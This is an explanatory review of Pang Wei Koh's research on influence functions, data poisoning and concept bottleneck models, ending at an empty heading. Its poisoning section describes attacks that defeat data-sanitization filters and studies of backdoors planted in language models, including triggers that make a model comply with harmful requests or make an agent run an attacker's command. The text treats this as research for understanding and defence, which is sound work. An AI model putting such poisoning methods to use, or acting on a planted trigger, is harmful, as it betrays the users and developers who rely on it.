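# Pang Wei Koh on distribution shift, influence functions and data poisoning

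## Koh's public positions, and influence functions since 2017

Pang Wei Koh is a machine learning researcher who studies how a model's behaviour depends on the data it learned from, and why models that do well in testing fail in use. He is an assistant professor at the University of Washington. Schmidt Sciences' profile *Pang Wei Koh* also lists him as a visiting research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and as a Singapore AI Visiting Professor. His best-known work falls into four lines:

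- influence functions, which estimate what each training example did to a model;
- data poisoning, the sabotage of a model through its training data;
- concept bottleneck models, which predict by way of concepts that people can name;
- distribution shift, the difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use.

Koh says the aim of all this work is reliability. In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Reliable machine learning in the wild*, Koh (2022) argued that researchers urgently need to develop and test their methods in the settings where people will apply them. In 2024 he won an early-career fellowship from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, which lists his project under "Assurance". Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes a model that would answer a medical question by first looking up papers in credible journals and then clearly attributing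 its answer to them.

There is little to report about Koh's views on AI safety in the wider sense. His list of *Publications* includes *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang and many others. That report proposes ways for developers to make claims about their systems that outsiders can check, such as third-party audits and bounties for finding safety flaws. Because it has so many authors, it is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks. Koh also contributed to the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) in December 2023, but SCAI's page *Pang Wei KOH* (2023) has only his biography. He does not take a position on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation in any of these sources.

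### How an influence function works

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the average loss small, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how the loss curves around the trained model. Where the curvature is strong, a small change to the loss barely moves its lowest point, but where the loss is nearly flat, the same change moves it a long way.

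The direct way to measure what a single training example contributed to a prediction is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again, and comparing the results. Doing this for every example takes as many training runs as there are examples. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) instead used influence functions, which statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and very small datasets.

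The idea is to give one training example, z, a tiny amount of extra weight, ε, and work out where the best parameters go. At the trained parameters θ̂ the slopes of the average loss are all zero. The extra weight adds a slope of ε times the gradient at z, so θ̂ is no longer the lowest point. If the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl near θ̂, with Hessian H, the new lowest point lies at a distance of −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) for each unit of ε. Multiplying by the gradient at a test point turns this movement of the parameters into a change in the test loss:

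I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z from a training set of n examples is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I/n. If that number is positive, the model would do worse on the test point without z.

The H⁻¹ term distinguishes influence from similarity. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found training images of 7s that made the model less confident about another 7. A search for similar images cannot find these because pixel values are never negative, so the raw similarity of two images is never negative either, and every 7 in the training set would appear to help. The formula also gives more weight to examples with high loss, which is why outliers can dominate a model.

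### A worked example

A model with one parameter illustrates both the influence calculation and its error. Fitting a single value θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the loss ½(z−θ)² gives their mean, 3. The gradient of the loss is θ−z, which is −3 for z = 6, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. The influence of the 6 on θ is therefore 3. Multiplying this by −1/4 estimates the effect of removing the 6, a shift of −0.75. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual shift is −1.

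A test point at 2 has a loss of ½(2−3)² = 0.5 and a gradient of 1, so the predicted change in loss is 1 × −0.75 = −0.75. In fact, θ moves to 2 and the loss falls to zero, a change of −0.5.

The formula underestimated the parameter shift because it uses the curvature of all four points, even though one has been removed. It overestimated the loss change because it follows a straight line, while the real loss curve flattens as θ nears 2. The straight line gives a loss of −0.25, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative.

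Both errors come from using slopes measured at θ = 3 to describe a model some distance away, since removing one of four points is a large change. For a mean, the true shift after removing one of n points is always n/(n−1) times the estimate. That factor is 1.33 for four points and 1.00002 for 55,000.

### Avoiding the inverse

The formula looks impractical for a large model. A linear classifier with 7,840 parameters has a Hessian with 61 million entries, and a network with a million parameters has one with a trillion. The number of operations needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of its width.

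But the formula uses H⁻¹ only multiplied by one vector, the gradient at the test point. The product of H and a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. A procedure that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes Hv exactly, without constructing H, and takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

Koh and Liang used two methods to multiply a vector v by the inverse of H, using only products with H itself. Conjugate gradients, a standard algorithm, searches for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, which is the t that satisfies Ht = v. Each step passes over the whole training set. The faster method, which they adapted from work by Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), starts with v as its guess and repeatedly replaces the guess x with v + x − Hx, estimating H from one random training example each time. If H is the single number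 0.5 and v is 1, the guesses run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2, which is 1/0.5. The curvature must not exceed 1, so the loss may need rescaling. Each test point needs only one such calculation, after which the influence of any training example on it is a simple product of two vectors.

### Checks against retraining

Koh and Liang compared the influence estimates with the results of leave-one-out retraining on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 55,000 images and picked a test image that the model got wrong. They then removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence one at a time, retraining the model after each removal with the other images in place. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. The sampling method was also accurate after 50,000 single-example steps, fewer steps than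 there were training images.

Logistic regression suits the theory because its loss has one lowest point. Neural networks don't meet that condition, and their training often stops before reaching any low point. Koh and Liang also tested a small convolutional image classifier, with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its loss curved downwards in some directions. They added a damping term, a small constant that raises the curvature in every direction, so that the Hessian could be inverted. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.86.

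That is a good result for a very small network, and the way Koh and Liang retrained it helped. After removing an image, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again from random ones. This choice mattered a great deal in the later argument over whether influence functions work.

### Finding bad training data

The hospital experiment shows how the method can help someone debug a model. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features per patient, to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been. As a result, the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set.

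Influence functions helped show how a developer who did not know about the deletion could find the cause. Reading the model's coefficients did not help, since 14 features had larger ones than the indicator for being a child. For a randomly chosen child that the model got wrong, the four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples. The three who had returned to hospital pushed the prediction the wrong way, and the fourth pushed it the right way. A variant of the formula, which measures the effect of changing an example's features, pointed to the "child" indicator as a large part of the reason.

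Their other test concerned wrong labels. They flipped the labels on a random 10% of 4,147 training emails from the Enron spam dataset, then simulated a person who checks emails one by one and corrects any wrong labels. To decide which emails to check first, they ranked them by self-influence, an estimate of how much worse the model would do on an email if it had not trained on that email. Over 40 repeats, checking in this order found flipped labels and restored accuracy with fewer checks than going in random order or starting with the highest training loss. The ranking is useful because it needs no clean test data, which a person with a mislabelled dataset often lacks.

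In both experiments the researchers planted the fault themselves and used a linear model. Elsewhere in the paper, they used a large image network to compare how different models recognise fish and to alter training images to flip predictions, but they trained only its top layer, which amounts to logistic regression. The 2017 evidence that influence functions work in networks trained end to end comes from the 2,616-parameter model.

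### Groups of examples

Koh and Liang ended by asking how a whole group of examples, such as the patients from one hospital, affects a model, a question they could not answer. Adding up the influence estimates for each example gives an estimate for the group. But these estimates are local, meaning they are meant for small changes to the model, and removing a large group changes it a lot.

In the earlier example of four numbers, the estimated shift in the mean is zero for removing 3 and −0.75 for removing 6, so the estimate for removing both is −0.75. The true shift is −1.5, because the mean falls from 3 to 1.5. The estimate is half the true shift for every pair, so it still ranks the pairs perfectly.

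Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang found something similar in real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). Across several datasets and many kinds of groups, the predicted effect of removing a group correlated well with the actual effect, even when the error was large. They also proved that this correlation need not hold in general, so it depends on properties of the real datasets. Influence functions can therefore help identify which hospital's data matters most, but their estimates of the size of its effect are unreliable.

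### Are the estimates fragile?

The more serious criticism concerned deep networks. Basu and colleagues (2020) compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining and called the estimates "fragile". Their accuracy varied with the width and depth of the network, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the method of approximating the inverse, and even the choice of test point.

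Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the estimates often fail to match retraining and asked why. They split the mismatch into five parts:

1. **Starting point.** A large network has many equally good solutions, and retraining from random parameters may land in a different one. Influence functions describe what happens near the solution already found.
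2. **Damping.** The constant that makes the Hessian invertible also acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters. Retraining has no such penalty.
3. **Unfinished training.** Most networks stop training early. If retraining runs on for longer, much of the change comes from the extra training and has nothing to do with the missing example.
4. **Linearisation.** This is the straight-line error of the worked example.
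5. **The solver.** The product with the inverse Hessian is itself approximate.

Only linearisation and the solver introduce errors in the ordinary sense, and Bae and colleagues found that for most networks these were at least ten times smaller than the rest. The other three arise because influence functions and retraining measure different things. Influence functions track a quantity that Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, it is the result of removing an example's contribution while keeping the model close to its current parameters and its current predictions on the data. Influence estimates matched this quantity closely on tasks from regression to language modelling, but often failed to match the result of retraining.

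This explains why the small network of 2017 did well, since Koh and Liang had retrained it from the existing parameters, which removed most of the starting-point problem. The reply also seems right about unfinished training, because a developer looking for the effect of one example does not want the effect of another week of training.

The new quantity works well for finding mislabelled emails, because the developer is asking about the model at hand. But a writer who asks whether a model would have produced some passage without her book in its training data is asking about a different model, trained from the start without the book. The mismatch that Basu and colleagues measured, whatever its cause, still applies to her question.

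### Large language models

Influence functions are harder to compute for language models because the Hessian covers billions of parameters and there are far too many training documents to compute a fresh gradient for each one. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues approximated the Hessian layer by layer and applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. They tested the approximation against the quantity that Bae and colleagues had defined, since retraining a model of that size once per document was not feasible.

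Later researchers have reached different conclusions about how well such estimates perform. Li, Zhao, Li and Sun, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found poor results in most of their fine-tuning tests. One reason they gave was that a model's parameters can change without a change in its behaviour. Ilyas and Engstrom, in *MAGIC* (2025), returned to predicting the outcome of retraining. Their method differentiates through the whole training run, so it doesn't need to assume that the model is at the minimum of a convex loss function. It predicts the effect of removing data far better than earlier methods, but requires computation comparable to training itself for each output studied.

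Influence estimates can be less accurate when they are used to choose training data, because a rough ranking is enough. Koh co-authored *ICONS* (2025), by Wu, Xia, Shao and colleagues, which selects training data for models that handle images and text. It scores examples by how much their gradients help on several tasks and keeps those that score well on many. Training on a fifth of the dataset, chosen this way, gave 98.6% of the performance of training on all of it. Koh has also worked on influence-based reweighting for subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of groups change between training and use.

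OLMoTrace (2025), by Liu, Blanton, Elazar and colleagues including Koh, also connects a model's output to its training data, but does so by matching text. It takes a response from one of Ai2's OLMo models, finds stretches that occur word for word in the trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) the model trained on, and shows the user the documents that contain them. This takes seconds and requires no gradients or Hessian. It needs the full training data, which Ai2 publishes but most leading developers do not.

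A match proves that the text was in the training data, but it does not measure the text's causal effect on the answer. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and removing the one displayed might change nothing. A document can also shape an answer without sharing a phrase with it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang, Rajagopal, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens for the sources of facts that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned. Their gradient-based method was best at finding examples that affected the model's predictions, while a keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. OLMoTrace can often supply the passage a reader needs to check whether a claim has a source, but a developer deciding which data to remove needs an estimate of influence, and such estimates are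 still uncertain.

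## Data poisoning and data sanitization since 2017

A developer can use influence estimates to find the training examples that hurt a model, and an attacker can use them just as well to damage it. In their 2017 paper, Koh and Liang tried such an attack on a model that classified photographs as dogs or fish. The model had learned from 1,800 images and classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they looked for a change to the training images that would flip the prediction after retraining. Each altered image had to keep the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, so the change was invisible. Changing one training image was enough to flip 335 of the 591 predictions, or 57%. Changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

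These figures come from attacking each test image separately, with its own altered training set. In another attack, altering a single training image flipped the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test photographs of Koh's dog.

The set-up favoured the attacker. Only the network's top layer was trained, so the attack was on a linear classifier, and the training set was small. Koh and Liang expected the attack to get harder as the data grew. Measured in pixels, the changes to the images were less than 1% of an image's typical distance from the centre of its class. In the features that the network computes from the pixels, they were about as large as the corresponding distance, so a filter that examined the features might have caught them.

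### Certified defences

The common defence against data poisoning is data sanitization, which filters out anomalous-looking examples before training. A developer can test a filter against every known attack and still know little about how well it will work against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore tried to bound the damage any attack could do.

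In their setting, the attacker adds poisoned points, up to a fraction ε of the clean data, to raise the model's average error on ordinary test data. The defender removes every point outside an allowed region and trains on the rest.

The bound comes from comparing the trained model with any fixed reference model. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so the trained model's total loss can't be higher than the reference model's. The reference model's total loss is at most its loss on the clean data plus ε times its highest loss on any point the filter lets through. Because loss is never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed that sum either.

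If the reference model has an average clean loss of 0.05 and no point that passes the filter has a loss above 2, the bound with 3% poison is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. If points with a loss of 20 can pass, the bound rises to 0.65, which is too high to offer much assurance. Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the reference model that gives the lowest bound. The same search produces a set of poisoned points, which shows how close a real attack can come to the bound.

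The bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for loss on the clean training data to match loss on test data, and that the filter does not discard clean points that matter much to the model. It also requires a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, a filter that knew the true centre of each class. They tested it on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7, which contains handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish, the dog and fish photographs from the earlier experiment. With 30% poison, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4% on either dataset, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB, a set of reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter.

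A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. On the image datasets, relying on these estimates made little difference with up to 5% poison. With 30%, the poisoned points moved the estimated centres so far that the filter failed to remove them, and the error on MNIST-1-7 reached 40%. Steinhardt and colleagues meant the bound as a tool for designing defences, since computing it requires clean data that a defender under attack would not have.

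### Five filters and how they fail

The follow-up took the attacker's side. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, whose journal version appeared in 2021, set up a contest with fixed rules. The attacker sees the clean training data and the test set, knows how the defender trains, and may add up to 3% poisoned points. The defender sees only the mixture, discards the most anomalous 5% of each class, and trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises points on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. An attack succeeds only if it raises the test error substantially under every one of five filters:

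- The L2 filter discards points far from the centre of their class.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class centres.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and discards the points it fits worst.
- The SVD filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and discards points that stick out from them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter discards points whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.

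All five filters remove points that are unlike the rest. This works against accidental errors, such as corrupted records, because they seldom resemble one another. But an attacker can put many poisoned points close together, and the nearest-neighbour filter then passes them because each has close neighbours. The SVD filter tends to count the cluster's direction among the main directions in the data, so it tends to pass the cluster too. Fitting a cluster also reduces the total training loss more than fitting one stray point, so training lowers the cluster's loss and the loss filter passes it.

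Clustering does not get poisoned points past the L2 and slab filters, because 3% of the data can barely move a class centre. But because the centres stay nearly fixed, the attacker can predict which region these filters will accept and search it for the most damaging positions.

### Why two points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned points need not weaken an attack on two-class support vector machines or logistic regression. If some set of poisoned points leads the defender to a particular model, then copies of just two distinct points, one in each class, lead to the same model without increasing the total number of poisoned points.

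The theorem assumes that the defender minimises the average loss, with or without a penalty on large parameters. It also assumes that the allowed region stays fixed and is convex for each class, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside it. The theorem permits fractional copies, which a real attacker has to round.

For a support vector machine, this is because a point that incurs loss contributes to the gradient in proportion to its features. The combined contribution of several points in one class therefore depends only on the sum of their features. For example, points at (1, 5) and (3, 1) contribute the same amount as two copies of their average, (2, 3). If the allowed region is convex, the average of allowed points is also allowed. Points that incur no loss contribute nothing, so the attacker can leave them out.

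In practice the allowed region is not fixed, because the defender fits the filter to data that include the poison. Koh and colleagues argued that this usually helps the attacker, since a cluster of poisoned points makes the area around it look normal to the filter. Their experiments support this argument, but the theorem does not cover it.

### Three attacks

Finding the best poisoned points is hard because they affect the test error only through the model that the defender later trains. The three attacks deal with this problem in different ways.

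The influence attack uses influence functions to estimate how moving a poisoned point would change the test loss, then moves the point in small steps to increase that loss. It is general but slow, and took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on the Enron spam dataset.

In the KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, the attacker first chooses a bad model that still fits the clean data fairly well, then looks for points that would make training produce it. This makes a hard search easy, and the attack reached the same error in 27 seconds.

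The min-max attack grew out of the 2017 certificate and uses training loss in place of test loss. The original version chose points with such high loss that the loss filter caught them, which limited the error on Enron to 10%. Koh and colleagues then required the points to have low loss under a chosen bad model, and the error rose to 23.7%.

### Results with 3% poison

The table gives the strongest result on each dataset, measured by the error the attack caused against the most effective of the five filters.

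| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

For Enron, 3% is about 124 added examples. They raise the number of mistakes on 1,035 test emails from about 30 to nearly 250.

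Such leverage is possible because classifiers minimise a smooth loss with no upper limit, so a few points with huge losses can outweigh many ordinary ones. If a defender could minimise the number of mistakes directly, an attacker with 3% of the data could add only about three percentage points of error, at least on the training set, but that is too hard to compute. Filters help by limiting how large a point's loss can get. The L2 filter was essential for this reason, while removing the SVD and nearest-neighbour filters would have made no difference to the influence attack.

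The pattern across datasets fits the 2017 certificates. Koh and colleagues suggested that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate, but left the question open.

### Regularisation and the loss filter

Stronger regularisation, the penalty on large parameters, generally made poisoned models perform worse on Enron, although it seems like a natural defence because it limits how far any one example can move a model. Koh and colleagues kept the poisoned points the same and varied the defender's penalty over a hundredfold range. Against the L2 filter, which discards the same points whatever the penalty, test error tended to rise with the penalty. A heavily penalised model can't fit both the poisoned points and the clean ones, so it fits the clean ones less well. The result also suggests that the attacks do not depend on overfitting,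 which a stronger penalty would have reduced.

Of the five filters, only the loss filter still helps when the attacker has misjudged the defender's model, because the poisoned points have low loss only under the model the attacker expected. When the defender trained with a single pass over the data, or used logistic loss instead of the support vector machine's loss, the loss filter cut the damage considerably while the other filters did not. A stronger penalty could help the loss filter in the same way. But an attacker who expects this can choose points with a wider safety margin.

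Koh and colleagues gave the attacker so much knowledge because they held that a secure system should not depend on secrecy. Their results show what a well-informed attacker can do to a linear classifier, and a real attacker might be less successful. The filters were also fully automatic, whereas a person might have seen at once that a poisoned email, which was only a list of word counts, made no sense. The outcome is harder to predict with neural networks, because poison that works in one training run might fail in another that starts from different random parameters.

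### Language models: number or share?

Developers pretrain large language models on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Most research on poisoning these models concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, then does what the attacker intended. Backdoors are harder to notice than the Enron attacks, which had to spoil predictions on ordinary emails.

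In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the backdoor they tested took about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of model size. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models safer. The team pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

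Souly and colleagues found the same result in fine-tuning when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples it took to create the backdoor.

The damage to overall quality depends instead on the share of training data corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share of pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of that share, so the same number of bad documents does less harm in a larger corpus.

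The exponent of that power should be 2 if the loss is smooth around a well-defined minimum. A small share ε of poison then moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, as the influence formula predicts, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, the damage should grow with ε². Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to the large amount of information that language carries in rare examples. Their poison was random corruption, though, and a coordinated attack like those of 2018 might do more damage for the same share.

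Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor for a harder behaviour, running a command of the attacker's choosing, survives post-training. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

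The attack survived and was stronger in larger models. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% in the one with 1.7 billion and 93% in the one with 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. These rates are generous because a prompt counted as a success if even one of 32 attempts produced a bad command. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tasks, so standard testing would not have revealed the problem.

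The figure of 250 documents does not hold for this behaviour. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues got the 4-billion-parameter agent to run the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a similar run with 200 times as much poison. Each result comes from a single training run. The corpus stayed the same size, so reducing the number of poisoned documents also reduced their share of the corpus, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters for complex backdoors.

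### What current defences achieve

Developers already filter web text heavily, mainly for quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington and Ai2 tested how such filtering affects poison in the comment sections of web pages. They simulated poisoned comments on saved pages and ran the pages through the filters used for the OLMo models. Of the pages whose comments survived text extraction, about 5.5% passed the filters. The filters removed pages for reasons unrelated to the poison, and pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate of 7.2%. After allowing for pages without comments, Graf and colleagues estimated that poison could reach 0.13% of crawled documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of the OLMo data.

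Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and similar poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. A rewriter that preserves a text's meaning will also preserve false statements that read naturally.

Training on clean data after poisoning helps in some cases. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival, and fine-tuning on clean data left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and under 15% in their two largest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. One likely reason is that fine-tuning on ordinary questions can gradually reduce a general bias, but it never shows the model a backdoor's trigger and so has little chance to correct the behaviour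 it triggers.

Better filters would need to catch almost every poisoned document, because a few hundred can be enough for a simple backdoor. Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, so an anomaly detector has little to detect, as with the coordinated poisoned points in 2018. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time. They have not tested how much poison these measures would stop.

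Hu and colleagues are more hopeful about checking what an agent does. The harmful command must eventually run, whatever the trigger, so a developer can restrict the agent's permissions, confine it to an isolated environment or require a person to approve risky commands. They did not measure how well such checks work against their own backdoor, and the checks would not stop a model from repeating a planted falsehood.

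## Concept bottleneck models since 2020

Influence functions explain a prediction by tracing it to training examples. A radiologist reviewing a model's prediction about a knee is more likely to ask whether the model detected a bone spur, and what it would have predicted without one. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained models that let users answer both questions. These models first predict concepts that people can name, such as the severity of bone spurs, and then use only those concepts to make the final prediction.

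Researchers had built systems similar to concept bottleneck models for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues' method works with almost any neural network. It resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss that ties each unit to its concept. The model needs concept labels during training but not when it is in use.

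### Two losses and three ways to train

Call g the part of the network that turns an image x into concept scores, and f the part that turns the scores into an answer. The concept loss compares each score with the label c that a person gave, and the task loss compares the answer f(g(x)) with the correct one, y. For the knee X-rays, both are squared errors. For the birds, both are cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

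- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts. This suits f to corrected concepts, but in ordinary use f receives g's imperfect predictions.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions. This lets f compensate for g's typical errors, but prepares it less well for a person's corrections.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. This lets g adjust the concepts to improve the answer, at the risk that they drift from their names.

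With λ near zero, joint training produces an ordinary network. With a very large λ, it approaches sequential training.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose f is a weighted sum that gives bone spurs a weight of 0.4. The model grades the spurs in an X-ray at 1, but the doctor sees that the grade should be 3 and corrects it. The severity score rises by 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8, a large step on a scale from 0 to 3. This correction is called an intervention and requires no retraining. The doctor can also enter a value she knows is false to see how much the prediction depends on it.

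An intervention changes a value inside the model, so its effect on the prediction does not show what would happen if someone changed the knee itself. Swelling may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling score would then improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

The knee model in the paper used a small non-linear network for f, so the effect of correcting one concept also depended on the others. Corrections helped less when f was linear, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

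### Knee X-rays and birds

The knee dataset has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, and the model used 10 concepts to grade arthritis on four levels. The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. For a third test, called TravelingBirds, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in training, and the researchers shuffled the pairings when testing the model.

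| Model | Knee error, in grades (root mean square) | Bird species wrong | Species wrong, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary one with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by between two and seven percentage points. It helped when the backgrounds changed because many species share a concept such as black wings, so the model was trained on that concept against many backgrounds. Even so, the bottleneck models misclassified nearly half the birds on changed backgrounds, and Koh and colleagues did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

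Interventions improved accuracy on both tasks. Supplying the true values of two knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of concepts were corrected, partly because the groups were chosen at random. The independent model benefited most on both tasks, as expected from how it was trained.

All the corrections came from the datasets' labels, so they simulate an expert who never makes mistakes. The bird labels are also idealised, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts, chosen by majority vote within that species.

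### Leakage

In the joint knee model, setting λ to 0.01 made interventions slightly harmful. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found a likely reason in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained knee models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. Predicting severity from that concept's true value gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. Its score for the single concept must therefore have carried information about severity beyond that concept's grade. The independent and sequential models did not do better than predictions from the true value.

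Leakage occurs when a concept score encodes information beyond the concept it stands for. This is possible because the score is a continuous number, while the concept has only a few grades. A bone-spur score of 1.3, for example, can mean "grade 1, in a knee that looks bad for other reasons". In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) make the general point that training a score to predict a concept does not limit what else the score encodes.

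Leakage weakens the explanation because a doctor who takes the score to be only about bone spurs will attribute to them an effect that came from elsewhere. It also weakens interventions. If the doctor agrees that the spurs are grade 1 and replaces 1.3 with 1, the severity score falls by 0.12 with the weight above. This removes evidence the model was using without correcting any mistake about the spurs. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this effect to test for leakage, taking a model to have relied on leaked information if it becomes less accurate when given the true concept values.

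Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in independently trained models. One possible cause is the species-wide labels, since a network can get the leg colour right by recognising the species from the rest of the bird's body. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspected that the maps were unsuited to the task.

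That suspicion has a theoretical basis. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim studied methods that divide a trained model's output among its input features. Many such methods, including Integrated Gradients, which Margeloiu and colleagues used, are "complete" and "linear". Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and the output at a baseline input, and linear means that the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. For example, if a model with one feature outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, the feature's share must be 1 whether the output climbs steadily or overshoots to 2 and is on its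 way down. The share therefore does not reveal whether raising the feature further would raise the output. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) extends the problem to very simple functions with correlated features, and proposes giving shares to groups of features instead. Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question and evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Building concepts into a model makes such tests easy, because a doctor can change the bone-spur score and watch the answer, but the tests don't show how the network got from pixels to concepts.

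### Repairs

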